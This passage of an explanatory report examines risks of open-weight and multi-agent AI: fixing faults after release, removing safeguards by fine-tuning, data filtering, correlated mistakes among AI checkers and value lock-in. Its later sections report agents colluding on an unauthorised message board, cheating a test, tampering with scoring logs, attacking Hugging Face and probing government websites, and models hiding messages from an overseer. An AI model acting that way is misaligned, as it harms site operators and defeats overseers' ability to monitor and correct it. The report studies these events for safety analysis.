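Both rely on training several copies of a model in parallel. Each copy learns from a different part of the data, and the computers regularly combine what the copies have learned. This used to require extremely fast connections. Newer methods often reduce communication by a factor of up to 500, so ordinary internet connections may be enough. Startups have used these methods to train models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents. For one of these models, the computers combined their results only once every 38 minutes. The models did worse than others of similar size, though their developers mainly wanted to show that the method worked.

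Splitting a training run among cloud companies could help a developer avoid rules that apply only to large runs. If ten companies each did a tenth of a run of 10²⁴ operations, each would see only 10²³. The companies might notice the pattern if they shared customer information, but Kryś and colleagues think work on such checks is progressing too slowly.

Decentralised training could also be hard to stop. A network with no central computer can keep running if some of its machines fail or the police seize them. An open-weight model still needs specialised chips to run on a large scale, usually in data centres that a government can find. A fully decentralised network might remove that point of control. In 2025 nobody had yet built one for training, although some startups were trying.

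Kryś and colleagues nevertheless expect the largest companies to stay ahead. Distributed training changes where the chips can be but not how many are needed, and a company with hundreds of thousands of good chips can use any technique that works for volunteers. It may even help the largest companies by letting them draw electricity from several places when no single site has enough. Export controls on chips would also still slow a country down, because it would need the same number of chips.

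A volunteer network could contribute to misuse even if its models trailed the leading ones, since an older model may be capable enough for an attacker. Such networks would matter most if companies stopped publishing weights, because people could still train an open model of their own. They might also spread the economic benefits of AI more widely and let people contribute private data without handing it to a company. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether the networks would do more good than harm. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the leading models and defenders can prepare in time.

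## Whether faults can be corrected once AI systems have spread

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. That August the company published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people later downloaded more than three million times a month. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast the two releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. If someone had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a better version, but anyone with the faulty one could have kept using it.

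To correct a fault, somebody has to notice it, trace it to a particular model, make a fix, deliver the fix to every copy, check that it worked, and withdraw any copy that nobody can fix. The provider of a hosted model can do all of this itself. The developer of an open-weight model depends on the people who run the copies, and on even more people if the model passes through several companies, for instance when one adapts it to write medical notes, another compresses it to run on cheaper machines, and a third builds it into a hospital's software.

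| Step | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Chain of modified copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | The provider can monitor all use, but outsiders see only what it lets them test | Anyone can inspect the model, but nobody can monitor all its uses | Each company sees only its own part |
| Trace it to a model | The provider can record which version gave each answer | Easy if the operator says which model it runs | Hard, because any company in the chain may have caused the fault |
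| Make a fix | Only the provider can change the model | The developer or any skilled user can do it | Companies may have to redo their own changes on the repaired model |
| Deliver the fix | The provider updates everyone at once | Each operator decides whether to install it | Every company in between has to pass it on |
| Check that it worked | The provider tests one version and watches it in use | The developer can test the new version but cannot see who still runs the old one | Somebody has to test each variant |
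| Withdraw the model | The provider switches it off | Websites can stop offering it, but existing copies remain | The same, and copies may have new names |

### Noticing and tracing a fault

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer see what people do with it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) suggest that the developer can instead study how people abuse similar hosted models, examine the modified copies that users post publicly, and exchange warnings with other companies. These methods might reveal a new kind of misuse, but not a criminal running a private copy. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, which develops the open-weight GLM models. One of the developers with most to gain from open release therefore accepts that the problem is real.

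Tracing a fault to its source is easier than monitoring, but still unreliable. Researchers can sometimes infer which original model a modified copy came from, or put a hidden mark in the weights that survives some changes. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that a determined person can defeat both methods. Someone planting a *backdoor*, a harmful behaviour that only a particular input triggers, would have good reason to defeat them.

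People can also introduce faults by accident. Companies often adapt a model by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. Even harmless examples can make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. A hospital could install a model that had passed all its developer's tests, fine-tune it on medical notes, and end up with an unsafe model that nobody had tested. If the developer later published a corrected version of the original model, the hospital would have to fine-tune that too, and might make it unsafe in the same way.

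### How far a fix spreads

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, calls the release of open weights irreversible. The report explains that companies building on a faulty model inherit its faults, and that the model's developer cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt an update.

Incomplete adoption adds up quickly. Suppose a developer publishes three fixes, and 60% of operators install each one, regardless of whether they installed the others. Only 22% of operators would then have all three (0.6³), while 6% would have none (0.4³). The other 72% would have one or two. Eight combinations would be in use, and any of them might conflict with the next fix.

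The developer could avoid much of this by including all its earlier fixes in each new version. The 60% of operators who installed the third version would then have every fix. The other 40% would still be out of date, and operators who had modified the model would have more work to do.

A fix reaches far fewer users when it has to pass through several companies. If it has to pass through three, and each has a 60% chance of passing it on, only about 22% of users would receive a given fix (0.6³), and about 1% would receive all three of three separate fixes (0.216³).

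| Illustrative case | Users with the latest fix | Users with all three fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 100% | 100% |
| Open-weight model, separate fixes | 60% | 22% |
| Open-weight model, each version includes earlier fixes | 60% | 60% |
| Chain of three companies, separate fixes | 22% | 1% |

Nobody knows how many operators actually install fixes, and the rate probably depends on who benefits. Moonshot says the share of false claims in its own stress test fell from 23.4% for Kimi K3 to 8.3% for its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Most people who use K3 for honest work would want that improvement. A fix that stops a model from helping with cyberattacks offers them much less, and criminals would avoid it. If 99% of operators installed such a fix and the other 1% included all the criminals, it would not prevent any misuse.

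Open-weight developers can correct accidental faults much more successfully than they can remove dangerous abilities. An update that makes a model's medical advice safer helps patients at every clinic that installs it. But an attacker may need only one old copy of a model that can design a pathogen, however many other people have updated theirs.

The size of the best open-weight models gives companies some control over them. Kimi K3 has nearly three trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most people therefore have to use such a model through a hosting company, which can update or remove it for all its customers. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-funded, skilled groups, because running and modifying these models is expensive. Smaller models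 lack this protection, and today's large models will lose it once the necessary hardware becomes cheap.

Websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can also delete them. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misuse, but determined people can get a deleted model from somebody who downloaded it earlier. Tse and colleagues say that if a developer discovers after release that a model is unacceptably dangerous, society has to respond in other ways. For a model that is good at hacking, this could mean repairing the software it might attack, which is slow for the reasons the Firefox experiment showed. For a model that could help make a biological weapon, companies that make DNA to order could screen customers and refuse orders for dangerous sequences.

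### Models without safeguards

People have already modified many open-weight models to remove their safeguards. Casper and colleagues report "thousands" of text models fine-tuned specifically for this purpose. Bengio, Clare and colleagues, in the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, say only that "numerous" models have been modified to disable safeguards or perform harmful tasks.

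These counts do not measure harm, since some people may use a modified model only because the original refuses innocent questions, and many of the modified models may have few users. The evidence of harm is more direct for images. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Even if a developer knew which model the offenders had started from, it could not take that model away from them.

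Removing safeguards is easy because a model usually still has the knowledge it has learned not to share. A few harmful examples can undo its refusals, and an attacker can get the model to write those examples itself. Developers have tried to go further with *unlearning*, training that aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. The 2025 update reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. In some experiments that Tse and colleagues cite, ten examples on unrelated subjects were enough, which suggests that the knowledge had been hidden rather than removed.

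One skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, so most criminals would not need to do this work themselves.

Finding a fault in an AI system can lead to little action, as happened with Kimi K3. British and American government testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, according to TechInformed. This mattered because NIST, the American standards agency, had found K3 better at exploiting software flaws than GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks in June 2026. Moonshot has since released K3's weights. Stronger safeguards might have made little difference to determined attackers, who could have removed those too.

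### Preventing a fault before release

A developer that cannot reliably remove dangerous knowledge from a model can try not to teach it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words). They trained some on ordinary text and others on text without biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

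To find those documents, O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model list suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program then searched the training text for those terms. In the fuller version of the filter, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped this check and removed everything flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

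O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology related to dangerous work, though the answers were not dangerous themselves. A model could score 46% on the standard test by always choosing the longest answer, when random guessing would give about 25%. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder test in which a model could not compare the possible answers, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

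O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, in as many as 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid one of those other methods. This resistance is useful when a model is repeatedly copied and modified, because companies that adapted a filtered model for innocent purposes would be unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

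The protection has several gaps. In another test, O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a scientific abstract along with each question, and the models used it well. An attacker could therefore supply the missing facts through a search tool, although anyone who can find them that way needs the model less. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous subjects, largely prevented the models from using supplied facts. No combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the facts.

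Fine-tuning for 10,000 steps also takes little computing power, about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and anyone able to do that could probably continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material may be harder to obtain. The relatively harmless dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous version would require rare expertise. That might stop an amateur, but a government with a weapons programme already employs people with that expertise.

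The experiment used models much smaller and weaker than the leading ones, so it does not show how well filtering would work on those. A very capable model might use the related material that remained to deduce what the filter had removed. Casper and colleagues also report that one attempt to apply filtering to gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering seems to work better for keeping out detailed scientific knowledge than for preventing general behaviour such as insulting people, which a model can learn from almost anywhere. If the filter fails, the developer may find out only at the end of a long training run, and would then have to start again.

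### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking skills are especially difficult to filter out because repairing a flaw takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it. In October 2026, Moonshot tried to filter them out of one of the world's most capable open-weight models. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from training so that the new model would not extend what freely available models could do.

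Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%, but would make little difference to an attacker. If an attacker had two unrelated flaws to try, and the model's chance of exploiting each matched its test score, the released model would succeed at least once 96% of the time (1 − 0.19²), compared with 99% for the version without the cuts. The released model also kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over K3, which is consistent with AISI's finding that it roughly matched Mythos 5.

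The effect may have been small partly because Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further. If Moonshot filtered only the data for that later training, the model would have kept whatever K3 had already learned. Moonshot's aim of making the model excellent at programming may also have limited the effect. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of AI coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A model that can understand and repair complicated software is likely to be good at finding ways to break it, even if its training data included little about cyberattacks.

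The test also measured only how well the released model could hack, not how easily someone could train it to hack better. *Deep Ignorance* examined this kind of retraining for biology, but Moonshot's figures don't measure it for hacking. An attacker might recover the lost ability by fine-tuning K3.1 Pro on published attacks, or download DeepSeek's model, which scored higher on Moonshot's test.

That last option is a reason to think that releasing K3.1 Pro carried little *marginal risk*, the term researchers use for the danger a release adds to what already exists. But every developer can argue that its model adds little to the danger from the one before, and Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases accumulate. Five releases in a row that each raised the danger by 5% would together raise it by 28%.

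Moonshot left itself a short time to correct mistakes. It offered K3.1 Pro as a hosted model on 23 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, so for at most 12 days it could still change or withdraw every copy. Z.ai similarly let selected security companies test GLM-5.3 first, then opened hosted access to others, and published the weights only after completing its safety tests. These delays help if testers find serious faults and the developer fixes them, but tests by Fasano and colleagues showed that GLM-5.3 still lacked robust safeguards.

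### When a single provider misses the fault

A company that hosts its own model can fix every copy, but only if it notices the fault and wants to fix it. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the agents took public information from the Census Bureau and from two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. OpenAI found no sign that they had reached private information or changed anything at the commission.

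OpenAI says it did not know that its agents were probing federal websites (Elliott and Huo, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*). Transluce, an independent research lab, found further activity by searching public internet records. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes simple, unsuccessful attempts to hack an American education website and Canada's national archive. Cable, Chiu and colleagues found no case in which the agents obtained private information. Transluce could not clearly link some of the activity to OpenAI, so even agents that probably run on a company's own computers can be hard to trace from outside.

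Accounts differ on who noticed the activity first. Huamani and Burke report that OpenAI discovered it during a continuing review of its agents and that Transluce supplied further details, while Görgen credits Transluce with the discovery. The failure is striking either way, because Altman said the review concerned agents that OpenAI itself was training and testing, so the company controlled the models and could have recorded everything they did. OpenAI would probably find similar behaviour harder to notice among agents working for millions of customers.

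OpenAI has also been slow to tell others about known faults. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the company kept quiet for weeks about agents that had used the site as a message board. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned in August that an agent had broken into the website of Australia's public health system, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. Operators of affected websites cannot check for damage or protect themselves if nobody tells them.

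Commercial pressure can make a company less willing to look for faults. Görgen cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees had warned managers that new models were poorly monitored during tests. The managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Some months later, in July, OpenAI's models attacked the computers of Hugging Face. Görgen adds that OpenAI admitted another intrusion on 20 September, weeks after it had announced new safeguards, so its first fix was evidently not enough.

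OpenAI's control over its models was still valuable. After the Hugging Face attack, Altman said that OpenAI had been forced to pause model training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The developer of an open-weight model can pause its own work, but it cannot make others stop training or running copies. OpenAI's record is therefore a stronger argument for making companies monitor their models and report incidents than for giving up the ability to stop the models.

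### Bad updates and outside repairs

The ability to change every copy at once also means that one bad update reaches everyone. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, it replaced the old version instead of letting the update spread gradually as people chose to install it.

Slow adoption of updates protects some users from faults, but it also delays repairs. Suppose a developer releases a faulty update and publishes a repair four days later. With a hosted model, every user has the fault for four days. With an open-weight model, suppose 60% of users install the update and 60% of those promptly install the repair. Then 40% of all users never have the fault, 36% have it for four days, and 24% keep it after the repair is published. Fewer users of the open-weight model have the fault at first, but the total time users spend with it is greater than with the hosted model if the 24% keep the faulty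 version for about another week. A hosted provider can reduce the harm by trying an update on a small share of users first.

This comparison assumes that the provider agrees there is a fault. If it doesn't, users of a hosted model can complain or switch providers, but they cannot repair the model themselves. With open weights, a hospital that finds a dangerous error in a model's advice can fine-tune its own copy without asking anyone. It can also keep an old version that works well, whereas a hosted provider might replace that version overnight.

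Open weights also let outsiders look for faults that they could not find by querying a hosted model. Researchers can examine the model's internal calculations, or modify it to see what it might do without its safeguards. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's release of its R1 model allowed independent safety research on a system close to the frontier. Bengio and colleagues think that having more investigators makes somebody more likely to find a harmful flaw, though they say this "is not guaranteed". Attackers may also be able to use what they learn from the weights against similar hosted models.

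An outsider's repair, like the developer's, has to reach other users, but they also need a reason to trust it. Anyone can post a model and call it a safer version of a popular one. A clinic may be unable to tell whether a stranger's repair works or whether it contains a backdoor. Well-known research groups could test repairs and vouch for them, but users would still have to install them.

Outsiders can sometimes find a model's faults even if its weights are not published. Testers identified the problem with GPT-4o from its answers, and Transluce found the agents' activity in public web archives. A company can also let independent auditors examine a model's weights privately before release, as Bengio and colleagues suggest, and still be able to fix every copy afterwards. Its customers would benefit from much of the scrutiny that open weights allow, but they would depend on the company to act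 on the auditors' findings.

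## Whether many AI systems check one another and keep values diverse

Naam proposes that rival developers use their AI models to check one another's models, which works only if the models have different blind spots. Similarly, having many AI systems would preserve diverse values only if the systems gave different moral advice, because ten competing assistants that all give the same advice preserve no more variety than one.

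Suppose three AI checkers each miss 10% of faults. If they miss faults independently, all three miss 0.1% of them (0.1³). But if half the time they all catch a fault or all miss it together, and otherwise they are independent, all three miss about 5% (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1%), which is 50 times as many. Adding more checkers of the same kind hardly helps.

| Illustrative case (each checker misses 10% of faults) | Three checkers all miss | Ten checkers all miss |
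|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 0.1% | Almost none |
| One shared outcome half the time | 5% | 5% |
| A tenth of faults are hard: each checker misses 91% of those and 1% of the rest | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| One shared outcome every time | 10% | 10% |

*Correlated failure* means that different AI systems make the same mistake more often than they would by chance. Several research groups have tried to measure how common it is.

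### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both get it wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, pairs of models matched 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they guessed at random among the wrong options. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

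Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A regulator who counted them as independent checkers because they had different owners would have been badly misled.

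Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a more refined measure. Accurate models often agree because they are usually right. If two independent models each answer 90% of questions correctly, both will be right or both wrong on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). The measure counts only agreement beyond that level, as a share of the most agreement possible beyond it. In its simplest form, two models with 90% accuracy that were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions would score 0.5, halfway between independence and complete agreement. The full version also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

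Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. As models become more capable, people will find it harder to spot their mistakes and will rely more on AI checkers. If this trend continues, those checkers will also become less independent of the models they check.

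Both groups also had models mark one another's work, which is closer to what Naam has in mind. In Kim and colleagues' test, the marker accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it could not recognise the right answer to a question it had got wrong.

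Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers from 39 others without an answer key. The markers gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84, and a weaker link remained after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% against 41%.

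An AI system marking another's work without an answer key has only its own knowledge to go on. Checking is easier when a computer can test the answer, for instance by running a program to see whether it works, and gaps in knowledge that the systems share then do less harm. Deception is harder to check this way because nobody has an answer key for what a model is hiding.

Correlated mistakes can also harm people who never chose to rely on AI. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a model picked at random from a varied set, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of these rejections were mistakes. But an applicant whom one model ranked too low often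 failed to get an interview with the other employers too.

### Forecasts that go wrong together

Averaging several forecasts usually beats relying on one, because people's errors partly cancel out. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested whether this works for AI by giving 568 yes-or-no questions about real events to three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. All three tended to overestimate the chance that something would happen.

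At the average correlation of 0.77, errors cancel very little. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate forecasters with no overall bias cuts the expected squared error by only 15%, compared with about half at a correlation of 0.2 and two-thirds when their errors are independent.

However, the comparison with people probably exaggerates the problem. Spiro defines a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who knew nothing and answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcome is the same for both. Some of the correlation among the models therefore reflects events that were hard for anyone to predict. The human range also comes from earlier research, and the same method might give a different range for people answering these 568 questions.

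### The choice of baseline

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise a broader version of this objection. Any claim that models agree too much depends on what level of agreement counts as normal, which researchers have to choose. Kim et al. and Goel et al. based that level mainly on the number of possible answers or the accuracy of each model. Neither accounted for some questions being harder than others.

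Jo and colleagues reanalysed the data with a statistical model from educational testing, which estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. In the smaller set of results that Kim and colleagues had used, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. In the larger set, which consists mainly of open-weight models, some excess agreement remained. Those models fell into two clusters that seemed to reflect who had built them and from what, rather than which subjects they were good at.

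But adjusting for question difficulty can also hide a flaw that the models share. Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is for AI, so Jo and colleagues inferred it from how many models got it wrong. If every model has the same flaw, the questions it affects look hard, and the models' agreement on them then looks normal. When the researchers examined OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared unrelated, and their resemblance emerged only as models from other companies were added. The researchers also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any amount of agreement.

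They leave open which explanation is right for the smaller set. Someone who relies on AI checkers faces much the same danger either way. In the third case in the table above, the checkers have no flaw in common and a tenth of the faults are hard, yet all three miss 7.5% of faults. The explanation matters more for choosing a remedy. A model with different training might catch a fault that others miss because of how they were trained, but if the fault is hard for every model, the remedy is a much better checker or a different method.

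### Choosing models that fail differently

A user who wants independent checkers needs a way to find them before they fail. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using a file-compression program. Two texts take up less space when compressed together if patterns in one help predict the other. Tieman and Markou repeated the comparison with scrambled versions of the texts to remove the effects of length and of which characters the texts contained. The remaining similarity measured how alike two models were in the way they put their answers together.

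Pairs of models that differed more on this measure made fewer of the same mistakes on ten unrelated tests. The correlation was modest, averaging −0.22, but it was negative on all ten. After the analysis controlled for this measure, differences in what the answers meant did not predict fewer shared mistakes. Two models can therefore express different opinions and still make the same mistakes.

Tieman and Markou then used the measure to pick groups of five models and had each group decide by majority vote. These groups gave slightly more right answers than equally capable groups picked without the measure, and fewer wrong ones (11.4 per 100 questions, compared with 12.7). When four of the five models had to agree, the main difference was that the chosen groups answered fewer questions.

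Careful selection removed about one wrong answer in ten. This is useful, especially because the method needs no access to a model's weights, but it is far less than independence would provide. Tieman and Markou suspect that the benefit was small partly because the 38 models, from 20 providers, varied so little.

All this research concerns questions with known answers. How often two models would miss the same attempt at deception is unknown, and it could be more or less often than their record on exam questions suggests.

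### Failures between agents

Even checkers with different blind spots can fail if they start to work together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines *collusion* as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. It can arise without anyone intending it. When German petrol stations began to adopt automatic pricing software, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, which suggests that the programs had learned to avoid undercutting each other.

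AI systems can also hide messages in ordinary-looking text. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 got secret messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, and the older GPT-3.5 did so 18% of the time. The models did better when they shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. A checker closely related to the model it inspects may read that model's hidden messages more easily, but it is also more likely to have the same faults.

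*Conflict* is the opposite failure, in which agents with different goals end up worse off than they needed to be. It can happen even if every agent faithfully serves its own user. In a test that required AI agents to share fishing grounds, pastures and limits on pollution, the best of 15 models avoided ruining the resource only 54% of the time. In another test, AI agents ran eight imaginary countries, and all five models tested showed some tendency to escalate disputes. Similar models are poor at checking one another, but they might have fewer conflicts, because each could reason that the other would probably make the same choice.

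Mistakes can also spread from one agent to the next. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. At first it could correctly answer about 96% of factual questions about the articles from the text, but by the eighth rewrite it could answer fewer than 60%. Attacks can spread the same way. Other researchers showed that a single malicious image could spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents, in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, reaching a million would take 20 steps. Such an attack should spread less easily among varied models, unless the same trick works on all of them.

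OpenAI's agents colluded in July 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face's computers. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate, supposedly isolated environments used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the test they were taking. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with its logs. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack and together pursued goals that none could have achieved alone.

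The agents did not act as a check on one another. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned explainer based on the investigation, reports at least 20 transcripts in which an agent questioned whether to take part and three in which an agent considered warning people. The investigators found no evidence that any agent tried to warn anyone.

If each of the 700 agents had even a 1% chance of raising the alarm, independently of the others, the chance that none would do so was below 0.1% (0.99⁷⁰⁰). Either each agent was extremely unlikely to warn anyone, or their decisions were far from independent. Human conspiracies of that size usually leak, which is one reason coups are difficult. This one did not leak, but the agents all worked for one company, so the case is better evidence about relying on many similar agents than about relying on rivals.

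### General intelligence in a group of agents

A group of agents might also be much more capable than any of its members. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI may first appear in a network of less capable agents with complementary skills, which they call "patchwork AGI". Most safety testing assumes instead that AGI will arrive as a single system, which its developer can examine before release.

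Tomašev and colleagues give the example of AI agents producing a financial report. One agent plans the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse them. The first then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone. The researchers expect the market to encourage such arrangements, because a specialist is often good enough for a task and costs less than the best general model. Common standards for communication between agents make the specialists easier to combine.

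A patchwork AGI could arise without anyone intending to build it, so it might go unnoticed. It could emerge gradually as agents gained skills, or suddenly if someone released a better program for dividing work among existing agents. People might remain involved, but only to do narrow tasks the agents assigned them. A test of any single agent would miss it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members could solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep working together.

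The hypothesis was more persuasive when Tomašev and colleagues proposed it. They noted that most models at the time could not complete software tasks that took a person more than three hours. The best models of late 2026 often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. As single models become more general, there is less need for a patchwork to make up for what they lack. But the Hugging Face attack showed that even capable agents can achieve more together, so testing them one at a time would still be unwise.

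If the hypothesis is right, counting developers could give a false impression of how widely AI power is distributed. Thousands of companies might each own one modest agent, while the most important capability belonged to the network as a whole and none of the companies controlled it. Tomašev and colleagues propose several layers of defence, including controlled markets for agents. They say this would be robust if the layers mostly failed in different ways. AI systems that check one another have to meet the same condition.

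### Whether people and AI narrow each other's values

Correlated mistakes matter for values too, because AI systems learn from people who are also learning from AI. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop will eventually lead whole populations to settle on false beliefs that are hard to change. The paper uses "lock-in" to mean that beliefs become dominant and persist, which can happen without anyone seizing power.

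In their mathematical model, many users and one AI estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user keeps gathering evidence and tells the AI what they believe. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. The users mistakenly treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, when it partly consists of what they told it earlier. They count their own opinions twice, become more confident, and pass that confidence back to the AI.

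The outcome depends on how many users there are, how much weight the AI gives each user's belief, and how much weight each user gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. If the product of these three numbers is greater than 1, the group is certain not to settle on the truth, and in simulations it became confident of something false. If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. With 100 users, even low trust is enough to push the product above 1, since both weights only need to exceed 0.1.

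The threshold is less alarming if an AI with more users gives less weight to each of them. If it gives each of its 100 users a weight of one-hundredth, for example, the product exceeds 1 only if people trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people, at least, tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

Having several AI systems could also help in this model. With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, a single AI gives a product of 4, well above the threshold. If the users are divided equally among five AI systems that learn only from their own users, each loop has a product of 0.8 and people reach the truth. But this protection disappears if the five systems learn from one another's output, because that connects the separate loops. Qiu and colleagues also warn that giving everyone a personal AI might only replace one large echo chamber with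 many small ones.

They also ran a simulation in which 100 AI agents played people with opinions on four topics from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the agents consulted an AI "authority" that had read all their opinions, then updated their own. On every topic, the group moved towards one end of the range of views. However, the same small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both the authority and all 100 people. Copies of one model may converge much more readily than real people, who have different experiences and talk to one another.

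The evidence from real users is more relevant but harder to interpret. Qiu and colleagues examined about 840,000 conversations that roughly 167,000 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. The variety of these ideas fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5.

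Their second test was whether variety began to fall faster when a new version of a model, trained on more recent human data, replaced the old one. On their main measure, it did at all three version changes they could study, though other measures gave mixed results for one of them. They then followed the most active users individually. All six measures pointed towards a loss of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

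This is partial support at best. Qiu and colleagues call it early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The messages also show what people asked an AI about, not what they believed. Someone who learned that GPT-4 was good at a few tasks might write about fewer subjects without changing their opinions.

Spiro looked for AI's influence among forecasters on the website Metaculus. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, people's forecasts moved towards what the AI models would later predict. But this was because both were moving towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for that, no significant influence remained. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The forecasters were also much better at forecasting than the models, so they had little reason to copy them. People who ask an AI how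 to vote or raise a child may be easier to influence.

### The character of a few widely used models

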